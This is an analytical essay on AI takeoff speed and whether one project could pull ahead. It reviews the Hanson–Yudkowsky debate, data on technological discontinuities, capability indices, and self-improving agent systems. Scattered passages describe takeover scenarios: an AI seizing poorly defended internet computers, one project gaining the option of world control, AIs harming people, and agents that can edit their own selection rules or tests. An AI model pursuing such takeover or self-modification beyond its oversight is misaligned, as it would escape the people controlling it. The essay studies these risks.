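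AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine now reaches 800, the record has risen by 200 units, or 100 years of progress, in five years. Subtracting those five years gives a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts called a jump of more than 10 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large. It called a jump *robust* if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it.

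The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists the events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

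Nuclear weapons are the best case for Yudkowsky. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump that AI Impacts counts as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Thesize of the jump depends on the measure, since nuclear explosions were not clearly cheaper than conventional ones of the same size. Physics also explains only part of the suddenness. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* partly attributes the suddenness to increased production of uranium and plutonium.

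I think the transatlantic flight of 1919 is a more useful example for picturing a jump in AI, because the underlying technology developed gradually.

An AI that needs several abilities at once to do research unaided could arrive suddenly even if each ability improves gradually. The speed of transatlantic travel jumped in this way. The Wright Flyer's top speed in 1903 was about 30 miles an hour, which ocean liners reached only around 1909. But early aeroplanes could fly just a few hundred feet, and crossing the Atlantic took a range of about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes' speed and range both improved for sixteen years without affecting the record speed for an Atlantic crossing. Once their range was sufficient, a single flight raised the record about fourfold. Anyone who had plotted both trends could have predicted the jump.

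Other results favour Christiano. Grace reports that features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Features also jumped more often than measures of overall performance. This fits Christiano's claim that sudden changes tend to happen in things that people aren't working hardest to improve. The two AI trends in the study were smooth by its standards. Chess ratings had no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018, and AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition.

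AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. It calls this a loose upper bound on the chance that an arbitrary technology will have one, because the researchers went looking for jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tried to avoid this selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. It judged that 12 had undergone a big discontinuity and guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gave about four in 50, or 8%. AI Impacts had studied eight of the 50 and found large, robust jumps in three, so the guess of a third is at least plausible.

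Neither percentage transfers easily to AI, because AI advances so much in a year. A commenter on the same post imagined a secret American project that had spent about $1 trillion on AI when the biggest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate AI computing power was then growing, this ten-thousandfold leap would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead, which wouldn't have counted even as a moderate discontinuity. On a trend that rises tenfold every year, a ten-year jump means a factor of ten billion, so AI could change the world suddenly without being counted as a discontinuity.

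### The bet on the mathematical olympiad

When Yudkowsky and Christiano talked directly in 2021, they had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky expected the world economy to grow at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds. Christiano expected AI to attract enormous investment and transform the economy first. His test was whether the economy would double over four years before it first doubled over one year. He also expected fewer surprises like AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, once enough people were working on AI to make the intermediate advances. Both views implied fairly steady growth for the next few years.

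Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually settled on a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, against Yudkowsky's 16%. Christiano put the chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at 4%. A gold medal would be two-to-one evidence for Yudkowsky's view, while no gold would be only about 1.1-to-1 evidence for Christiano's.

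Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed the result. He had said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But neither model solved the hardest problem, and he had said he would raise it by less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest ones.

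The bet was better evidence about the speed of progress than about its smoothness. Christiano had noted that there was almost no trend to extrapolate and that few people had been investing in theorem-proving. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that a three-person team at OpenAI began its work a few months before the contest.

The medal doesn't look much like a jump, either, and it fits Christiano's picture of gradual progress rather well, even though he lost the bet about dates. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who rated the five solved problems 25 or below and the unsolved one 50. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and in 2024 its specialised AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40. The new models were mainly more reliable,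 solving all five problems with a single submission and no logical gaps.

### Progress without self-improvement

Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on huge amounts of data, also challenged the assumptions of the 2008 debate. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, a September 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that the success of deep learning had changed his views a good deal. He said developers could make progress on a problem by using 10,000 of Google's AI chips, and called this "a way of getting powerful capabilities without RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. He said that in 2008 he had focused on his strongest argument against Hanson and missed a more boring way Hanson could be wrong.

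Yudkowsky did not withdraw the original argument. He said he had always meant self-improvement to explain how AI would go much further once it was advanced enough, not how it would reach the human level. He still thought that a sufficiently smart AI would undergo an intelligence explosion if people lost control of it. Ngo answered that the old argument rested on an unstated assumption that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant, and Yudkowsky agreed that people should state such assumptions.

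This admission counts against both sides of the original debate. Hanson had thought it plausible that AI needed a vast stock of knowledge entered piece by piece, but general learning methods worked much better than that. Yudkowsky's 2008 account left little room for a long period in which AI was useful, widely available and still dependent on people. OpenAI's Codex, which wrote computer code, made AI research a little easier in 2021. If Codex counts as a mediocre self-improver, the mediocre stage has already lasted more than five years, and Yudkowsky's forecast of a month was far too short. He could reply that only an AI able to redesign itself without human help should count. His forecast could then still be right, but that definition excludes the machines that Christiano's argument is about.

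### Have the scores jumped?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the composite Epoch Capabilities Index, a rough guide to recent progress, began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024. Growth in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete sped up by 40% around October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested four measures and found acceleration in three.

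These are changes in slope. After September 2024, the best score rose in a roughly straight line, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI's estimate. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have fallen steadily further behind, but no single model would have accounted for the whole gap.

GPT-4 came closer to a real jump. It led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader after February 2024, with the steps between leaders becoming quicker but smaller. Christiano had predicted something like this for a crowded field.

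The latest scores may show progress speeding up. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026, up from 154 for Gemini 3 Pro a year earlier. That 20-point gain compares with the 14 points the trend implied, so the score came about five months earlier than expected. Part of the difference may come from Epoch recalculating the whole index as it adds models, which can move earlier scores by a few points. Globaia leaves open whether the November rise was a one-off or the start of a steeper climb.

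A smooth index can also hide sudden changes in what AI can do. GPT-3 roughly continued the earlier trend in predicting text, but the writer Gwern argued in 2021 that no one could tell from that trend when a language model would stop being a toy and become useful. Yudkowsky called it a shell game to cite smooth underlying curves and then promise smooth effects. Christiano answered that he was willing to predict effects too, including the jobs AI does and the money people pay for it, and invited Yudkowsky to propose a better measure. Without one, it is hard to test the claim that the important changes will be sudden. But Yudkowsky's complaint also applies to the index, which doesn't identify the score at which AI could carry on its own research without people.

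## Could one machine pull ahead of everyone else?

A steep rise in AI ability could advance dozens of firms together, or it could put one far ahead of the rest, even if the rise were smooth. In December 2008 Hanson wrote that the AI sector might well grow very quickly, and that "the real sticking point" between him and Yudkowsky was *locality*, the claim that the growth would happen inside one project.

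### Why Hanson expects the gains to spread

Hanson divides an AI system into its *architecture*, meaning its most important and least modular features, and its *content*, the many small parts that developers can add or replace separately. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he imagines a large community of developers who have paying customers, follow common standards and share content. If AI improves mostly by accumulating content, no project in that community gets far ahead of the others, even if all of them improve quickly.

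Hanson made the same point in 2010 with a parody about cities. By his figures, the land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, roughly a quarter of the value of all land in rich countries. In the parody, anyone with a deep theory of why cities work could build a better one on an empty fifty-mile square, sell the land for trillions and spend the profits on an even better theory. Nobody worries about this, because a good city depends on getting many details right, and Hanson thinks the same is true of minds.

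A project could still pull ahead if a few architectural insights mattered enormously. Hanson considered a system that finds twenty insights, each of which doubles its power and gives it just enough extra ability to find the next. Its power would grow about a millionfold. He thought this was nowhere near enough to match the capacity of the whole world, which he put at ten orders of magnitude above a single human's. A system that started with one human's capacity would need about 33 doublings to get there. Matching the whole world is a demanding standard, since conquerors have rarely outproduced everyone else combined.

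Projects also gain by trading. Hanson's 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky* argues that futurists picture small self-sufficient groups, like the tribes people evolved in, although innovation in each part of the world now depends on advances in all the others. If ten equal projects publish everything they find, and their findings simply add up, each advances ten times as fast as it could alone. If one project stops publishing but keeps reading, it has ten projects' findings while the others have nine, so it moves about 11% faster than they do. If the others then stop sharing with it, it has only its own findings, while each of them still has the findings of nine projects.

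Hanson argues from history that the winners' advantage has shrunk from one major transition to the next. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, whereas farming and industry left much smaller differences between leaders and followers. In June 2008 he concluded on Overcoming Bias that the next transition should bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

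One reader objected that farming and industry are ideas, which spread by copying, so nobody should have expected the first farmers' descendants to replace everyone else. Another pointed out that farming methods are hard to hide, while a firm can keep an AI's code on its own server. The second objection is more damaging because Hanson himself attributed the trend toward shared gains to information leaking more easily. The trend is therefore a reason to expect shared gains from AI only if AI designs leak too.

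### Why Yudkowsky expects one project to keep them

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of what makes competition more or less unequal, such as differences in resources, leaks and the number of rivals. He added *recursivity*, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

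He also distinguished three kinds of technology:

- On a smooth landscape, nobody takes everything even if nobody shares.
- On a steeper one, a leader who keeps its findings pulls ahead, but sharing can prevent this. He guessed that nanotechnology belonged here.
- On a landscape with cliffs, one participant eventually makes a discovery that gives it the option of taking over, whatever everyone shared beforehand. He put AI here.

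Hanson replied that any technology can look winner-take-all if people expect their rivals to treat it that way, so Yudkowsky needed a further argument that AI was special.

Part of that argument was that AI designs don't transfer. If two AIs each form their own concept of an apple, whatever they later learn about apples is effectively in two different languages, even if they run the same code. The barrier is much higher between different architectures. Yudkowsky noted that nobody writing an AI program in 2008 bought ready-made learned content to plug into it. An AI could modify its own source code far more easily than it could sell the modification to an AI with a different design, so the improvements, and the further improvements they led to, would stay within that AI.

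Hanson answered that new technologies usually start out in many different styles, like steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail, and then converge on standards. He thought AI researchers neglected compatibility because they were more interested in writing papers than in building real systems.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right. Most language models now share a broadly similar architecture, as Hanson's account would suggest. Yudkowsky was right that learned content can't be moved directly between designs, since a developer can't copy what one model has learned about apples into another. But developers can transfer knowledge through ordinary language by training one model on another's answers, a technique called *distillation*.

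Yudkowsky's other reason was speed. In one scenario, laboratories run emulated researchers at 10,000 times human speed, and one state discovers, fifty minutes before anyone else, how to make them think 50% faster. Those fifty minutes give its researchers the equivalent of nearly a year of human thinking time, in which they may find two more improvements of the same size. By contrast, he thought a modern computer sent back to 1950 would not let its owner take over the world, because making more such computers requires a whole supply chain of chip factories.

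### Two projects, three months apart

The effect of compounding is easiest to see in two projects that exchange nothing and follow the same curve, one three months behind the other.

If two machines each double in ability every year and one has a three-month lead, the leader is always about 19% ahead, because ability grows by a factor of 2^0.25, or about 1.19, in three months. This is still true after ten years, when both are about a thousand times as able as they were. Compound interest at equal rates preserves a relative lead without enlarging it, although Yudkowsky often described a leader's advantage as compound interest.

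Now suppose the growth rate rises with ability, as on the earlier four-year curve, A = 1/(1 − t/4)², where t is in years.

| Years elapsed | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.89 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 16 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 3.5 | 64 | 28 | 2.3 |
| 3.75 | 256 | 64 | 4 |
| 3.9 | 1,600 | 131 | 12 |

The follower is exactly three months behind in every row. The ratio explodes only because more and more progress fits into those three months.

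If hardware stops both projects at 1,600, the leader gets there after 3.9 years and the follower three months later, and from then on they are equal again. Before then, the leader is at least four times as capable as the follower for about three and a half months. Whether it stays ahead permanently depends on what it can do in that time. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AIs.

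In this model, if leaks let the follower copy enough to stay only one month behind, the ratio at 3.75 years is 1.8 instead of 4. So the sharing Hanson describes and the feedback Yudkowsky describes can both be real, and the outcome depends on whether ideas spread faster than ability grows.

### What AlphaGo Zero changed

In October 2017 Google's DeepMind laboratory announced AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo. Earlier versions had learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing itself, had a simpler design, and reached a superhuman level in three days. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side. People had accumulated knowledge of Go over centuries, and the program played better without any of it. He argued that this should not have happened if content mattered as much as Hanson thought.

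Yudkowsky also thought that, on Hanson's view, no single laboratory should have got so far ahead, because AI projects would rely on parts from a whole market of suppliers. DeepMind had needed few such parts. Go programs had also gone from no real chance against a professional to far beyond any human in about two years, without improving their own design. He conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, and that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI.

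Hanson had already responded on Overcoming Bias to the earlier AlphaGo victories. He granted that a single innovation sometimes makes a big difference to a product, but said that such innovations are rare and that most value comes from many small ones. After AlphaGo Zero, he added that computer science had long had simple, general tools with superhuman performance, such as methods for sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He agreed that architecture can matter a lot in a simple tool, but he doubted that any last simple tool would let one team outdo the rest of the world across all the tasks in an economy. He admitted that nobody could easily prove either view wrong.

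One of Hanson's readers pointed out a weakness in this reply. Earlier Go programs were complicated combinations of tools, and AlphaGo Zero outperformed them with a simpler design. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists, among the things that could change his mind, big, lumpy innovations that greatly improve a system's performance. AlphaGo Zero looks like one, though only within a narrow field.

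Daniel Kokotajlo later commented under Yudkowsky's post that the same was largely true of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple, off-the-shelf architecture and a lot of computing power beat more specialised programs. These models are better evidence about architecture than Go is, because language covers so much more. But they also learned from an enormous amount of human writing. In 2008 Hanson had told Yudkowsky that an AI would need some way to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Training on text turned out to be one such way, and Hanson's main mistake was to overestimate how laborious it would be.

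None of this gives much support to locality. DeepMind published its method, and in May 2018 Facebook released an open-source program based on it. A simple design may be easier to discover suddenly than a complicated one, but it is also easier to copy.

### How far apart are the developers?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough measure of how quickly a new ability spreads beyond one firm. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the time between when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score and when the open model's weights became public. Epoch AI made a similar comparison on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and separated the public ones from those with secret questions.

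| Estimate | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Raschka: Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, on release (4 November 2026) | 64 days |
| Raschka: the same model on 3 December | 93 days |
| Raschka: Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 3 December | 177 days |
| Epoch AI: average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*: public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
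| *How far behind are open models?*: private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so measuring it on a release date gives its lowest value. The lag is longer on private benchmarks, which suggests that some open models do better on familiar tests than their general ability warrants.

The leading closed developers are even closer together. Willison (2026) reports October scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*: 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Kimi, and 53 each for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Four developers in two countries were within five points of one another.

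These short, steady lags look like the world Hanson describes, but they can't show that a lead will never compound, because the follower in the two-project example stayed three months behind under both kinds of growth. At today's pace, a three-month lead means having a somewhat better model. In the explosion that Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed, with ten years of progress in six months, the same lead would amount to five years of progress.

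The public figures also leave out what firms keep private. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have models "far more powerful" than any they have released, according to people familiar with them. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Nobody has published a measurement of the gap between released and unreleased models. The best indication is from August, when *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) described an internal model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and generating data. It was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

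If a firm's best internal model is three months ahead of its best public one, a rival three months behind the public model is six months behind the firm, unless the rival also has secret models. Anthropic and OpenAI both have them, so secrecy may widen the gap between those two and everyone else more than the gap between them.

Secrecy could also slow the followers down. Staff at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and a rival can't distil a model that it can't query. The effect would depend on how much the followers rely on distillation. American laboratories strengthened their defences against it before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared. She Zongming (2026), in the Chinese column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, takes the model's progress as a counterexample to the charge that Chinese developers depend entirely on copying. The progress is fair evidence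 against complete dependence, but it doesn't show how fast these developers would move if they had no access to the leaders' best models.

A firm's share of the world's computing power also limits how much it gains from a lead in software. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, counted four substantive providers of closed models in its review of 2025. That makes the market concentrated, but the count doesn't give each provider's share of the world's chips. If a firm holds a fraction s of all AI computing power, its machines do more work than everyone else's combined once its software is more than (1 − s)/s times as efficient as theirs. That threshold is three times for a firm with a quarter of the computing power, and nine times for a firm with a tenth.

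If software efficiency triples every year, a three-month lead makes a firm dominant only if it already holds about 43% of the computing power. If progress is twenty times as fast, three months brings as much progress as five years did before. The leading firm's software is then 243 times as efficient as its rivals', and the firm needs less than half a per cent of the computing power. Locality therefore depends partly on speed, since a fast enough explosion could make a firm dominant even if its lead and its share of the chips were ordinary. The calculation assumes that the firm keeps its three-month lead as progress speeds up, and that software keeps improving without more hardware for experiments.

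Chip manufacturing supports Hanson's view. Even Google, which designs its own chips, relies on other companies to make them. Such a firm can't yet improve its whole supply chain on its own, and its suppliers share in its gains.

### Do a thousand copies make one machine?

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected "a single coherent cognitive system" to take off, while Hanson expected a varied population of AIs trading with one another. A firm that runs thousands of copies of one model fits neither description.

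The copies are a single machine in the sense that they have the same weights, so they have all learned the same things in training, and the firm can replace them all with a better model at once. Yudkowsky allowed in 2008 that AIs built on the same architecture by the same programmers might be able to share what they learned. But the copies also resemble a workforce, because they do different jobs, wait for the same computers and check one another's work.

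Counting the copies as a firm suits Hanson's argument because his precedents are about firms. Firms lose staff to rivals, sell products that others can study, and buy most of what they need. They also struggle to keep secrets, and Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources. When Hanson remarked that the world might notice a two-year takeoff halfway through and destroy the AI, Yudkowsky answered that maintaining security for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. The existence of the strongest models has already leaked, but a rival can't build a model just from knowing how powerful it is.

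But copies of an AI weaken the lesson Hanson drew from Engelbart, that a small team can't match the many small insights of a large community. A firm with a million capable copies has a large community in-house, and it can keep their insights to itself. The copies may all overlook the same things, and they can't entirely replace outside customers, but they would make it much easier for one project to advance on its own.

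Yudkowsky's argument is weakened less than it might seem if the explosion happens in a firm. He defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give some local entity the option of becoming the world's highest decision-maker, and a firm or a state could be that entity as easily as a single mind. But the project could no longer go unnoticed, because a developer that needs a large share of the world's chips is visible long before it dominates anything.

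He also pointed out that it is much easier to argue that AIs will keep up with one another than that people will keep up with AIs. If a thousand firms' AIs stay level and trade improvements, biological humans still can't install any of them. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and similar institutions to keep peace among themselves, and would not want to endanger these by robbing or exterminating people. That protects people only while the AIs depend on the same institutions that people do. Copies of an AI under one owner could settle their disputes without property rights, so Hanson's reassurance depends on his being right about locality.

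## How much of its own design can an AI system change today?

An AI can compound its project's lead only to the extent that it can improve itself. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument concerned a machine that could rewrite all of itself, including the part that makes the improvements, and the closest program at the time was EURISKO. Several newer programs can rewrite almost all of their own code, and a few have kept improving over dozens of rounds of rewriting. But the language model that writes the code usually stays the same.

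### The Gödel machine

The fullest theoretical version of such a machine is older than the 2008 debate. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite helps. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The searcher reasons from axioms about the hardware, the program's own code, the environment and the utility function, which is the measure of success that the machine has to maximise. The machine then works like this:

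1. The searcher generates possible rewrites, together with attempted proofs about them.
2. It looks for a proof that making a given rewrite now leads to higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is.
3. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the problem solver, the axioms or the searcher itself.

"Leaving the program as it is" includes searching for something better, so the machine won't accept a small improvement if it would do better to wait. The proof must also account for everything the new version will do, including its own later rewrites, which is why Schmidhuber describes all the meta-levels as "collapsed into one". The machine may change its utility function, as long as the new one is better by the standard of the old one. It may also build hardware. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a 100-year life spends ten years building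 itself a faster computer.

The proofs are hard to find. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If there are K possible instructions, a program of n instructions gets about 1/Kⁿ of the total. Suppose there are ten possible instructions, and the right program is 20 instructions long and takes 1,000 steps to write its proof. The search then takes around 10²³ steps, or about 3,000 years at a trillion steps per second. The machine could speed up its searcher, but only after finding a proof that the change helps.

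Many useful changes are also hard to describe in axioms. It may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the moment it takes to install the change, but it is much harder to prove that a new search tool will make an AI system better at programming, because that depends on how its language model responds to the tool. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Darwin Gödel Machine* and conclude that such proofs are impossible in practice.

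Logic also limits which changes a Gödel machine can make to itself. Any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to pass over some rewrites that would help. It also has difficulty establishing that its own reasoning is sound, because by Löb's theorem a consistent system can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine considering changes to its own source code runs into this problem, and that avoiding it could mean restricting which parts of the code the machine may rewrite, which would bring back a protected level.

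### Testing instead of proving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced proof with experiment. Their Darwin Gödel Machine improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the surrounding code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
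2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes this feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a programming test. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks tried on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects, up from 20% for the first agent. The run took about two weeks, or about four hours per new agent. The changes were the kind a good engineer might make, such as editing particular lines instead of replacing whole files, and making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best one. The archive was useful because the best agent's line of descent got worse twice, at rounds 4 and 56.

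The gains carried over to later rounds. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the modifications, the resulting agents improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. So it helped that the agents making the changes were also improving. It is an open question whether the full system would have kept improving beyond 80 rounds.

The program couldn't change its language model, the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the test. In Yudkowsky's terms, the model was the protected level, as the brain has been for science. But the improvements also helped with other models. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent scored 59.5% and the original agent scored 19%. With OpenAI's o3-mini the difference was smaller, 33% against 23%.

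Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has sped up the training of the Gemini language models it is built on. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes how these models propose programs, automated tests score them, and the best ones are used to generate further proposals. The system found a way to speed up one of the routines used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

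This is a real but weak feedback loop. If a 23% speedup saves only 1% of the training time, the routine must have taken up about 5% of it, so even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5%. Even on the generous assumption that a Gemini model trained with 1% more computing power is 1% better at finding savings, a later saving of 1% would become 1.01%. Every later training run can benefit from the faster routine, but Google DeepMind does not report how much AlphaEvolve improved as a result.

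AlphaEvolve also needs people to tell it what to improve. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a human programmer supplies the instructions, some initial code and the program that scores the results.

### Improving the improver

A system can produce better and better agents without getting any better at producing them. In their November 2026 survey, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues call the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes the *improver*. To find out whether the improver itself has improved, researchers have to give the original and revised versions the same starting agent and budget, then compare what each one produces.

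The developers of the Huxley-Gödel Machine found that high-scoring agents don't always have the best descendants. Their system therefore judges an agent by its whole line of descent instead of its own score, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Liu et al., 2026) explains.

Three systems from 2026 have gone through a comparison of improvers.

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, handwritten procedure to turn test results into proposals. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) put this procedure into the same editable program as the rest of the agent. While working on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, the program added a memory that lasts between rounds and a tool for tracking which changes had worked. The researchers then froze the program's improver and moved the program to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Its score rose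 from 0 to 0.63 in 50 rounds, while the score with the original improver stayed at 0. Moving only the revised improver gave almost the same result, 0.62.

That is good evidence that the improver had learned something general, though the original agent's scores of zero exaggerate the difference. The original agent scored zero because it didn't put its answers in the required format, so some of the gain came from fixing the format.

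The advantage also largely disappeared over a longer run. When both versions could keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, the experienced one reached 0.64 and the one that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that is not statistically significant. A grader designed by people scored 0.67. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

**AIDE².** In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one research agent rewrite another. They accepted a rewrite only if it did better, at the same cost, on data that the agent being rewritten couldn't see. In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that their company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. That same agent made the rewrites, which makes the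 comparison less impressive, because the system's gains also relied on those two years of human work.

Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an *ignition test*. They put one of the improved agents in charge of the rewriting and compared it with the human-designed agent over three runs each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-designed agent, but the researchers consider three runs too few to be conclusive. Both averages were also suspiciously close to the first run's 0.778. The tests may have left little room for higher grades, or improving the code around a model may raise its performance only so far.

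MetaRSI-v1 can change more of itself than the other two systems. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), it edits its training data, its surrounding code and its model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It also decides the order of these changes and can revise the policy it uses to decide. The same model plays every role, so the gains can't come from a stronger model helping it.

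Liu and colleagues report that the revised improver gained 7.2 points in the second round, compared with 4.9 for the original. This is the clearest sign in the three studies of an improver getting better at making improvements. But the gain per round shrank with both improvers, and self-sustaining acceleration would require it to grow. Smaller gains in points may not mean smaller gains in ability, because test scores have a maximum. The budgets in the comparison also exclude the resources used to revise the improver.

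| System | Measure | Original improver | Revised improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | Gain on a new task after 50 rounds, improver frozen | 0 | 0.63 |
| Hyperagents | Final score after 200 rounds, improver still editable | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| AIDE² | Final grade after 50 steps | 0.782 | 0.780 |
| MetaRSI-v1 | Points gained in the second round | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| MetaRSI-v1 | Points gained over five rounds | 20.7 | 26.2 |

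### Layer by layer

These systems have opened up parts of the meta-level, but to very different degrees.

| Layer | What can change it now | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and surrounding code | The agent itself, within hours | The limits of the experiment |
| Model weights | Training, partly on data the model produces | The training recipe and its limits |
| Training method | AI systems can propose and test changes | The goals, and usually which changes to adopt |
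| Procedure for proposing and selecting changes | The proposing part, in some 2026 systems | Usually the rule for selecting |
| Tests | A few experimental systems | Nearly everything else |
| Hardware | AI systems can propose parts of a design | Checking, adoption and manufacture |

A model can't correct its own weights the way a programmer corrects a line of code, because nobody knows which of its billions of numbers to change for a given improvement. But it can generate its own training material. Liu and colleagues describe a system in which one model plants bugs in real software, tries to repair them, and learns from both, though its training algorithm stays the same. Zhang, Hu and colleagues considered agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but left this for later work because training a new model takes so much computing power. The rounds of a few hours are therefore possible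 mainly because the model stays fixed.

AI systems mostly contribute individual pieces to training methods. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote in October 2025 that the field had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". The article adds that people still set the goals, design the experiments and judge which changes count as progress. AI systems have taken on more of this work since then, but the published self-modifying systems still start with goals and tests that people chose.

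AI systems can propose changes to hardware, but the feedback is slow. In 2025 AlphaEvolve suggested removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, and the new circuit had to pass checks that it still worked correctly. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve has since become a regular tool for designing the next generation of these chips. It also found better rules for managing fast memory in two days, a job that had taken people months. But AlphaEvolve can't install a new circuit in the chip it is running on, so even a design finished quickly can't be used until the next chip is manufactured.

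It is easier to let a system change its selection rule and tests, since both are software. Zhang and colleagues have preliminary results from letting hyperagents change how they choose parents. They kept the selection rule fixed in their main experiments to isolate the effect of the other changes, and they note that fixed selection and testing also make the system more stable and safer.

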